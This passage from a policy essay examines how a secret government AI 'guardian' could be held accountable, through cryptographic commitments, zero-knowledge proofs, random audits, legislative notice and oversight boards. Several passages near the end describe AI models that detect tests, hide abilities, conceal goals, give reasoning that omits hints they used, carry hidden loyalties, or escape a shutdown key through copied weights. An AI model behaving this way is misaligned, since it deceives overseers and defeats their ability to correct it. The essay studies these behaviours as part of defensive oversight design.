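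Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved a general version in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*. When one of two players openly commits to a strategy before the other replies, the leader's lowest and highest possible payoffs are at least as high as that player's lowest and highest equilibrium payoffs when both choose at once. The strategy can include random choices, as the guard's does.

This advantage has limits. Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players, and a guardian would face many. One reason may be that the others also react to one another, and a published rule could help them coordinate. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) also shows that a leader who can commit only to a range of actions, and then chooses freely within it, can do worse than if she had made no commitment. This doesn't happen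 when the available ranges divide the whole scale into neighbouring intervals, in which case her payoff lies between those of full commitment and no commitment. A government that published some of a guardian's rules and kept discretion over the rest might do worse than if it had published none.

Finally, outsiders have to believe that the guardian follows its published odds of inspection. If one company's laboratories are inspected several times in a row, the cause could be chance or unfair targeting. Cryptographic methods can prove later that the selection was fair.

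### Detection methods and people who test them

Detection methods are the hardest part to classify as secret or public, because attackers can adapt to them. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Because this threshold is public, some criminals deposit $9,000 at a time, and in 1986 Congress made it a crime to split deposits to avoid a report. Banks must also report transactions that look suspicious, and they may not tell the customer. These confidential reports help catch some of the criminals who plan around the threshold, as well as the careless ones who exceed it.

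Keeping a threshold secret helps less if attackers can test it with little effort or risk. Suppose a guardian flags anyone who buys more than a certain amount of a chemical, and the limit is a whole number of litres from 1 to 1,000. A buyer who can see when he is flagged, and isn't punished for it, can find the limit in about ten purchases by halving the range each time. If each purchase carried a 20% risk of arrest, he would have only an 11% chance of completing ten. Swire made the same point about computers. Hackers can attack firewalls and mass-market software repeatedly with little effort or risk, so secrecy protects those much less than it protects a military base facing its first attack.

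Surveillance is different because the target usually gets no feedback. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) highlights a variable in Swire's draft, *L*, for how much an attacker learns from each attack. Someone whose messages a guardian reads learns nothing about the surveillance by sending another message, and Swire thought secrecy helps an eavesdropper a great deal. A guardian that quietly watched a suspect would keep its methods secret for longer than one that arrested him at the first alarm, but it would risk acting too late.

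Some methods still work after full publication. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel 2010) describes a fingerprint check that the United States used to keep known terrorists from entering the country. Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja studied the check using performance data from a government website. They found that a terrorist could get past it by making his prints harder to read, and that asking people with poor prints for more fingers would fix this. The improved check would work better than the old one even against terrorists who knew exactly how it worked, and the government began adopting a version of it. If officials had hidden the data, the weakness would have remained for any terrorist who found it by himself.

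Shapiro and Siegel conclude that a government should often release such information if society can make better use of it than terrorists can. They thought society usually could, because it had many analysts and terrorists had few. Capable AI could change that. An attacker with a strong model might exploit a published weakness within hours, while a hospital or power company might take months to fix it. A sensible government might then warn the organisations at risk first and publish later, as software companies already do with serious bugs.

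### Knowledge that is dangerous by itself

A guardian that looked for ways to destroy civilisation would learn some that could be dangerous to reveal. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The information may be detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or just an idea. For example, a capable government that learns an atomic bomb is possible has reason to try to build one. Bostrom adds that drawing attention to something already public can also help attackers, who have to search through countless ways of doing harm. If a guardian revealed which threats worried it most, it would spare them much of that search.

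Trying to hide an idea can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir by a British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. A guardian that deleted every mention of a particular experiment might show its enemies where to look.

Bostrom's later "vulnerable world" argument explains why such knowledge could be catastrophic. Suppose somebody discovered how to destroy a city with glass, metal and batteries. If one person in a million wanted to do it and the threat of punishment would not deter them, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world. Censorship would only delay attacks, since other people could rediscover the method, and no government could confiscate all the glass and batteries. Bostrom thinks the remaining protection would be preventive policing, in which states watch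 everyone closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. In his illustration, everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, and machines interpret the recordings. He says little about the dangers of such a system but doesn't claim they are small.

This is probably the best argument for giving a guardian great power, but it is a weak argument for hiding the guardian, since people would know they were wearing the tags. If the method of destruction were easy, the guardian would need to conceal that method and whatever signs of preparation it was looking for.

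Some people want to go further and classify AI research the way the United States classified nuclear research. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about designing nuclear weapons and producing their fuel was "born secret", meaning it was classified from the moment anyone created it, even a private citizen who had seen no government documents. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a similar law for AI, which could keep sensitive research away from rogue groups, but does not specifically recommend prioritizing it.

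Physicists, not generals, began the secrecy around the atomic bomb. In 1940 Leo Szilard and his colleagues held back a measurement indicating that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Withholding this one result may have slowed the German project considerably. But the secret was narrow, and most of the science behind the bomb was already public.

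Mark and Scher expect American courts to treat a broad ban on publishing AI research as a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens. Judges presume such orders unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which its author had put together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information, by which time its attempt had made the article famous. Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects an AI's algorithms but not its weights, so the weights, which most need hiding, may also be the easiest part of a guardian to restrict by law.

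Nuclear secrecy was also backed by a physical barrier that AI secrecy may lack. A country that knows how a bomb works still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. Advanced AI needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, which may be a similar barrier for now, but researchers keep finding ways to get more from each chip.

### Rivals who can see the project

A government might hide a guardian to stop other states from attacking it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival project that might give its owner dominance or escape its owner's control. States might begin with espionage, then secretly damage the system's training, then launch cyberattacks on its power supply or cooling, and use missiles as a last resort. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

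Secrecy would probably be a poor defence. Satellites can spot a large computing centre in the desert, and building one underground would take three to five times as long. The project would also employ hundreds of people whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe or hack. A rival government might know more about the project than the voters who paid for it, as with Daniel Kokotajlo's imagined secret AGI company.

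Failed secrecy can be more dangerous than openness, because a rival that sees a guarded building full of chips may assume the worst. Hendrycks and his co-authors want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack or is surprised by one. They also want states to accept inspections that distinguish threatening projects from ordinary commercial AI. They suggest that an AI inspector might one day examine code on site and report only whether the project has kept to its agreed limits.

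However, inspection reassures a rival only if the inspectors find something the rival can accept. Other countries would fear a guardian that belonged to one country and had authority over the whole world. Its owners would then have a real security reason for secrecy, but only because they had designed a project that other countries could not accept. Sharing control or agreeing on a limited mandate might remove that reason. Such an agreement would be very hard to reach, and a government that thought a catastrophe was close might not wait for it.

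### Does a large lead make secrecy unnecessary?

Anyone can read the code of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, but that doesn't help a person beat it. Similarly, a guardian far ahead of every adversary could publish its mandate, its rules and much of its design without giving them a realistic way to beat it. Publishing would be riskier for a guardian only slightly ahead. If revealing its abilities and general approach saved competitors six months of work, a guardian eight months ahead would lose three-quarters of its lead, while one ten years ahead would lose 5%.

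But anyone can also run a copy of Stockfish, and the copy plays as well as the original. The further ahead a guardian was, the more valuable its weights would be to a thief, who could also use them to search for blind spots in private. KataGo, a freely available AI, plays the board game Go better than any human, but that lead did not protect it once its opponents could practise against a copy. In 2022 researchers trained a program to beat it, and the next year Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used a similar strategy to win 14 of 15 games against it without a computer's help during play.

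A large lead may also be hard to maintain through secrecy. Bostrom suggests that information may leak faster as a military leader pulls further ahead of its rivals, and that staying more than about one generation of weapons ahead might be impossible. Inventing new generations sooner would then speed up both sides' progress without making the leader safer. If the same applies to AI, a guardian's owners might protect their lead better by slowing down than by compartmentalizing information further.

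A large lead therefore weakens the security case for hiding a guardian's abilities and rules, but strengthens the case for hiding its weights. It also makes public knowledge more important, because no outside institution would be strong enough to resist a guardian that its owners misused. However, the guardian's managers would know the size of the lead better than anyone else, and those who wanted to keep their secrets could always say that rivals were catching up.

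### How temporary secrecy lasts

A guardian would probably start with a small lead, when the case for secrecy is strongest. Its builders might sincerely promise to open it up once it was safe, but the record of such promises is poor. Wartime secrecy about the atomic bomb became permanent law a year after the war ended. The US government's wartime power to keep inventors' patent applications secret also became permanent, in 1951, and now covers more than 5,000 inventions. President Bush kept renewing Stellar Wind's short-term authorisations for years. In 2011 the CIA released what were thought to be the government's oldest classified documents, First World War papers that included recipes for invisible ink.

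Restrictions on information also spread more easily than they shrink. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 American homeland security officials, and 67% said that the use of "sensitive but unclassified" labels had grown since 2000, while only five people said it had fallen. By then the government had more than 100 categories of such information. The survey measured officials' impressions, and the September 11 attacks were an unusual cause of growth, but few of those who added labels had any reason to remove them later.

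Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that access to secrets gives insiders status and that many of them owe most of their power to it. Such people can keep a secret going without lying if they find the case for releasing it slightly unconvincing each time. A secret that officials must renew every year lasts ten years on average if they renew it 90% of the time, and 100 years if they renew it 99% of the time.

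A deadline therefore works better if someone without a stake in the secret decides on renewals, and if each part of a guardian has its own deadline. The guard's location can become public the next morning. A detection method can stay secret until a better one replaces it. For targets, American criminal law provides a model. A judge must normally have people notified within 90 days after a wiretap on them ends, but can postpone the notice. Intelligence surveillance has no such general rule.

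Overseers with clearances should see logs at once, because they cannot stop misconduct this year using a log they can read only after ten years. The public could see most entries later, after officials had removed dangerous knowledge and the names of innocent people. Old logs would also help researchers judge whether the guardian worked, which is hard to judge from a quiet period alone. Shapiro and Siegel warn that a full list of failed plots would teach terrorists what to avoid. That is a reason for delay, but a weaker one after the methods have changed.

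The guardian's weights should have no automatic release date, since even an old guardian might be more dangerous than anything a criminal could build. But a later government could inherit a working guardian along with the secrecy rules its founders wrote. Bostrom raised this worry about large government databases, which citizens might trust the present government, but not its successors, to use well. The founders could reduce the danger by requiring each new legislature to renew the guardian's mandate in a public vote, but they would have to tell the public that the guardian exists.

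## How a secret system can be checked without publishing its secrets

If overseers read a guardian's logs immediately but the public waits years to see them, its managers have time to rewrite an embarrassing entry, and they could show overseers one version and release another. Cryptography can make such tampering detectable without releasing the logs early, and related methods let someone prove a claim about secret data without disclosing the data. These methods can establish only narrow facts, such as whether a record has changed, so people still have to decide whether an operation was lawful or wise.

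### Fixing a record before anyone can read it

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope left in public view. Suppose a guardian's operators must record every order to watch someone. For each order, a clerk would:

1. write the record and add a long random number to it;
2. run both through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters called a digest;
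3. publish the digest and keep the record and the random number secret;
4. release both when the secrecy period ends, so that anyone can run the same function and compare the result with the published digest.

Changing one letter of the record produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same digest. The clerk therefore can't swap the record later. Without the random number, a reporter could run every likely target's name through the function and look for a match.

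A far more powerful computer might still recover the secret from an ordinary digest. For very sensitive material, *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) points to the Pedersen commitment, which no amount of computing can reverse. In a toy version, the clerk gives the record a number *m* from 0 to 10, picks a random *r* from 0 to 10, and publishes the remainder when 2^*m* × 3^*r* is divided by 23. If *m* is 5 and *r* is 7, she publishes 18. But *m* = 6 with *r* = 0 also gives 18, and every other *m* has some *r* that does the same, so the 18 reveals nothing about the record. However, a clerk who could calculate these alternatives could later claim a different record. The calculation is easy with 23 and impractical today with numbers hundreds of digits long, but a large quantum computer could do it, so auditors would need to open such commitments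 before one exists.

The clerk also needs somewhere to publish that she can't edit afterwards, such as a newspaper. In 1995 the company Surety began printing a digest in *The New York Times* every week so that its customers could prove when their documents existed. One digest can cover many records if the clerk hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one digest remains. To show that one record belongs to a set of a million, she needs to reveal only about 20 other digests. Publishing one digest a day also hides how many orders the guardian received.

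### Sealed surveillance orders

American police can ask a judge to order a technology company to hand over a customer's data. Judges often seal these orders and forbid the company from telling the customer. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts forget many sealed orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. He proposed a public cover sheet for each order, giving facts such as the suspected crime and how long the seal would last.

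Frankle and colleagues designed a cryptographic version of his idea, in which everyone posts to a public ledger that nobody can edit:

1. The judge posts a commitment to the order and the date on which the seal ends.
2. The agency posts a commitment to its request for data, with a proof that the request matches a judge's order.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and the agency's entry, hands over the data, and posts a commitment to what it sent, with a proof that this fits the order.
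4. When the seal ends, anyone can ask the court to open the judge's commitment.

The proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they show that a claim is true and reveal nothing else. The agency can prove that the email address in its request is the one in the order without showing the address. If linking a request to a particular order would reveal too much, the agency can instead prove that the request matches one of the past month's orders.

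The paper mentions a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. Under this design, no judge would have posted a commitment to the forged orders, so the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof.

The courts could also publish totals without any judge revealing her own figure. Suppose three judges issued 4, 7 and 2 orders. Each splits her number into three random pieces that add up to it and sends one piece to each of three higher courts:

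| | Court A | Court B | Court C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with 4 orders | 90 | −50 | −36 | 4 |
| Judge with 7 orders | −20 | 65 | −38 | 7 |
| Judge with 2 orders | 11 | −30 | 21 | 2 |
| Sum | 81 | −15 | −53 | 13 |

Each court sees only random-looking pieces, but the three sums add up to 13. Frankle and colleagues' design splits each judge's figure among the twelve regional appeals courts, so the figure stays private as long as one of those courts keeps its pieces secret. In tests with made-up data, where one computer simulated all the courts, the appeals courts' share of the work for 1,000 judges took under 20 seconds. Questions such as how many judges had issued more than ten orders took much longer.

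The design has gaps that its inventors acknowledge, including that it trusts judges to post their orders. An agency and a company that agreed to break the rules together could post nothing, and nobody would notice unless the data turned up as evidence in court. Whoever sets up the proof system could forge proofs by keeping some secret numbers from the setup, so a secret agency should never set up the system that checks it. Frankle and colleagues propose that several institutions generate these numbers together, since one honest participant is enough to prevent forgery. In 2018 MIT News' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* reported that the team was exploring a prototype with federal judges, but no court appears to have announced that it uses one.

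Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a related scheme for the surveillance court, which would let outsiders verify that an agency's actions matched a legal ruling they could not read. The scheme would catch an agency that disobeyed the court, but it would not have helped much with the bulk collection of phone records, where the basic problem was the court's secret reading of the law. Proofs of compliance are much more useful when the rule itself is public.

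### Comparing two warheads without looking inside

Arms inspectors face a similar problem when a country offers warheads for dismantling. They need to know the warheads are real, but the country can't let them learn the design.

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) illustrates its method with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold equal numbers of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the buckets match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in each. If the totals match, he can be fairly confident that the bags did too, because a pair rigged to hide a difference would have had only a one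 in ten chance of being the one he left unchecked. He learns almost nothing about how many marbles each bag held, because he doesn't know how many were already in the buckets.

For warheads, bubbles that neutrons create in a detector take the place of the marbles. The country being inspected secretly loads detectors with the "negative" of a neutron image of its warhead. The inspector then has neutrons fired through a warhead into the loaded detectors. If the warhead matches the negative, every detector ends up with about as many bubbles as an unloaded detector would have with nothing in the way, so the result does not reveal the warhead's design. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014) describes this method and relies on computer simulations.

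A dishonest host could prepare a fake warhead and a matching fake negative. To prevent this, the inspector randomly decides which loaded detectors go with the trusted reference warhead and which with the test item. With one reference and one test item, the host has a 50% chance of going undetected once and about a 3% chance of doing so five times in a row. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) considered a host who presents nine fakes alongside one real reference, with nine fake negatives and one honest one. There is a 10% chance that the honest negative is paired with the reference, in which case everything matches and the cheating goes undetected. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which they assumed the test would miss 10% of the time. The host's overall chance of going undetected is therefore 0.1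 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, and a second independent round cuts it to under 4%.

Philippe and colleagues also ran the first physical test. They hid patterns of aluminium and steel cubes under a metal cover and compared each with a reference pattern. The identical pattern gave a flat result, and the test clearly detected a pattern with its sides swapped and others with a steel cube added or removed. It was less decisive when they replaced one steel cube with aluminium, since a result that unusual would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time.

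Later devices avoid preloading. The *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report* (Marleau, 2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, describes two systems that place a detector between two items and rotate a mask around it. One half of the mask is the inverse of the other, so when it blocks radiation from one item, it lets through the corresponding radiation from the other. If the items are identical, the detector's count stays constant. Inspectors can open and examine the equipment because it never holds a secret. In August 2025 the Sandia team measured two weapon-like assemblies, without their explosives and electronics, at the Pantex plant in Texas. Both systems collected the data needed to confirm a match and detect a difference.

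Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, tested an inspection procedure in twenty laboratory trials. Inspectors never see the count, only an alarm if it falls outside agreed limits. Marleau warns that small fluctuations, added up over many saved measurements, could still reveal design details.

All these systems show only that two objects are the same, so the inspectors must already trust at least one of the warheads, perhaps because they picked it from a deployed missile. The same limit applies to a guardian. An inspector could compare digests to confirm that the weights running today are the ones that evaluators tested last year, without giving anyone a copy. But if the tested version had a hidden loyalty, the running version would have it too, and the check would still pass.

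### Opening records at random

Commitments make a small audit much more powerful. Suppose an agency has committed to 1,000 surveillance orders and 5% of them break the rules. An inspector who opens 60 at random has a little over a 4% chance of finding no violation. The total number of orders hardly matters. With a million orders and the same 5% rate, a random sample of 60 would still miss every violation less than 5% of the time, so a small audit is also useful for a system that takes millions of actions.

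Finding rare violations takes much larger samples. If only 1% of the 1,000 orders are illegal, the inspector will miss them all more than half the time, and she would have to open about 260 for a 95% chance of finding one. For a very large pile, the sample size needed for a 95% chance is roughly three divided by the rate of violations. The battlefield system in the earlier example, which broke the law in 0.1% of its recommendations, would need a sample of about 3,000 rather than 100. A random sample could easily miss a single illegal order to watch a judge, so inspectors should also search deliberately for orders against sensitive targets.

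The calculation depends on three conditions:

- The agency must commit to the records before it learns which ones the inspector will open. Otherwise it could tidy up those 60.
- It must not be able to withhold any. If it could exclude 5% of its orders as too sensitive, it could exclude all 50 illegal ones, and the sample would always be clean.
- The inspector has to recognise a violation when she reads it. If she spots only half, her chance of missing all of them rises from 4% to about 21%.

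A guardian could choose which laboratories to inspect in a way that outsiders can check. The laboratory described earlier complies if it expects an inspection on 11% of days. At the start of the year, the guardian's managers commit to a secret number. Each day they hash it together with the result of a public lottery, and inspect if the digest falls in the lowest 11% of possible values. At the end of the year they reveal the number, and every laboratory can recalculate the schedule. The managers couldn't steer inspections towards a company they disliked, because they fixed their number before the lottery draws.

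### Deadlines, boards and notices to legislators

Somebody also needs the right to open the records. Frankle and colleagues' ledger gives each order a public expiry date, so citizens can see when a document is overdue. The government's missed deadline for publishing the surveillance court's March 2026 ruling shows that a date alone may not be enough. A stronger rule would make the legal authority lapse if the document wasn't published on time, so that delay would hurt the agency instead of the public. Patel sees the court opinions already released as a sign that the government could disclose more about secret AI than people assume.

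Beyond reports on high-risk AI, Deeks's proposed statute would ban AI from the command and control of nuclear weapons, create a joint congressional committee on AI, and require notice of certain AI decisions, much as the War Powers Resolution requires the president to tell Congress within 48 hours of sending troops into hostilities. She also suggests an expert board with access to classified systems, perhaps modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Patel supports this but thinks such a board would need a much wider mission and more money. She wants Congress to set minimum staffing for the agencies' internal overseers and let them report directly to its committees. Unless its members had fixed terms and protection from dismissal, a new board would be as easy to disable as the existing one was in January 2025.

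Governments usually notify legislators too late, or about programmes rather than decisions. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, would require a government to notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising the use of an autonomous offensive cyber weapon. The notice would identify the targets and foreseeable side effects and confirm that officials had assessed whether the harm was proportionate, but would omit the underlying intelligence. Committee members could then question the staff who made the assessment in closed session. Malik and colleagues argue that officials can easily falsify a form but would struggle to maintain a false story under repeated questioning. They admit that nobody has tested this in classified oversight and that legislators have little incentive to do such work.

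They examined committees in six countries and concluded that at most one, in the United States, could lawfully receive such a notice today. The others' laws often grant access to secrets in general and withhold particular operations:

| Country | What stands in the way |
|---|---|
| Britain | The committee and the prime minister must both be satisfied that the operation is over |
| Australia | The law excludes past, present and proposed operations |
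| France | The law excludes current operations and the government's instructions about them |
| Germany | The panel doesn't oversee the armed forces' cyber units |
| India | The defence committee has no right to classified briefings |
| United States | The rules cover covert action, but military cyber operations need only a quarterly briefing |

This count comes from the researchers' own reading of the statutes. They checked it with three runs of a language model, which all gave the same count, but this is a weak substitute for review by independent lawyers. The American gap is striking because the Pentagon must already tell Congress about a military operation to kill or capture a named person within 48 hours of the operation.

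Malik and colleagues take Canada as their model. A minister there can block a parliamentary committee's review of a current operation but must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does. Malik and colleagues would add the notice when an operation is authorised. But a guardian's operation would never end, so a minister could postpone the review forever unless the law set a date. The proposal also exempts purely defensive systems, and a guardian's owners would call it defensive.

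### Safeguards for a single government project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how to make AGI development safer if the American government takes it over. She would have Congress create a civilian board of technical experts with binding powers. The project would need approval from a supermajority of the board before starting to train a large model, continuing after the main stage of training, using the model internally, or giving it access to more systems. Before each vote, the engineers would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe. The president could nominate the board's members and the Senate confirm them, as with the boards that supervise American nuclear facilities.

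Other proposed safeguards address the shrinking number of insiders. Any member of the technical staff could briefly stop a training run, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. A worker with a safety objection could stay anonymous and send a representative to argue the case before a panel outside the worker's chain of command. A special inspector general with technical staff would audit the project. The Defense Department's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and the law requires those reports to be published within 60 days, without material that would harm national security.

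These measures address accidents and loss of control more than abuse. Hastings-Woodhouse does not cover the concentration of power in her report and would keep the board out of strategic decisions. The board could block an unsafe model, but not a safe one that a president was using to track opponents.

Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups deals with that danger more directly. Besides training AI to obey the law and auditing it for hidden loyalties, it recommends giving several independent bodies access to the most capable systems, so that no office has abilities its overseers lack. The two sets of proposals are reasonably compatible, but a legislature would have to act on both before the project becomes secret, because afterwards most members wouldn't know there was anything to regulate.

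### What people have actually tried

| Method | Stage by late 2026 | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| Published digests of records | In practical use | Dating documents; public logs of website security certificates |
| Digital zero-knowledge proofs | In practical use | Hiding the details of payments in some cryptocurrencies |
| Inspectors who choose their own files | In practical use | Norway's committee, among others, without cryptographic commitments |
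| Release deadlines | In practical use, sometimes missed | Surveillance court opinions |
| Committed surveillance orders | Prototype | Made-up data |
| Warhead comparison | Prototype | Metal cubes, plutonium samples and weapon-like assemblies |
| Deeks's statute and expert board | On paper | The existing privacy board is a partial precedent |
| Notice within 72 hours of authorisation | On paper | American rules on covert action and targeted killing come closest |
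| Binding board for an AGI project | On paper | Nuclear safety regulators are a partial precedent |

Although the mathematics of commitments is the best-tested part of this approach, applying it to an agency that resists inspection is the least tested. The warhead experiments suggest how long that step can take. The measurements at Pantex came eleven years after the *Nature* paper, and even then no foreign inspector or treaty was involved.

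### Missing records, missing inspectors and false reasons

A commitment protects only what somebody logged, so an official can evade it by never recording an order. Requiring two organisations to log the same event makes this harder, because both would have to omit it. For an AI, inspectors could also compare the logs with the computers' workload. If the chips did 100 units of work in a month and the logs account for 92, the managers would have to explain the other eight. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests research on energy monitoring to detect unauthorised training runs, and a similar method might expose unlogged work. It would probably miss small jobs, such as reading one person's messages.

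An AI's log may also be complete but misleading. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can tell when they are being tested, hide abilities and conceal goals. Models' explanations are unreliable even without signs of a hidden goal. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints about the answers to questions for the company's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Inspectors should therefore give more weight to the files a guardian opened and the actions it took than to its explanation of why. They could also rerun some of its decisions on slightly altered cases, preferably on their own computers.

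A government can dismiss inspectors or appoint friendly ones. Commitments offer some protection because the digests stay public after an inspector has gone, and an honest successor can still demand the records behind them. The managers could destroy the records first, but then everyone would know that records were missing.

Proving a violation doesn't ensure that anyone is punished. The CIA's inspector general established that agency staff had searched Senate files, and none of them lost their jobs over it. One way to create a consequence is to split the key that lets a guardian operate into the same kind of random pieces used for the judges' totals. A court, a legislative committee and the president could each hold a piece, with any two needed to renew the system's permission every month. Two of them could then shut it down by refusing to renew it, without waiting for a prosecution, and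 one alone could neither run it nor block it in an emergency. The arrangement fails if two holders belong to the same faction, or if someone has already copied the weights to a computer that doesn't require the key.
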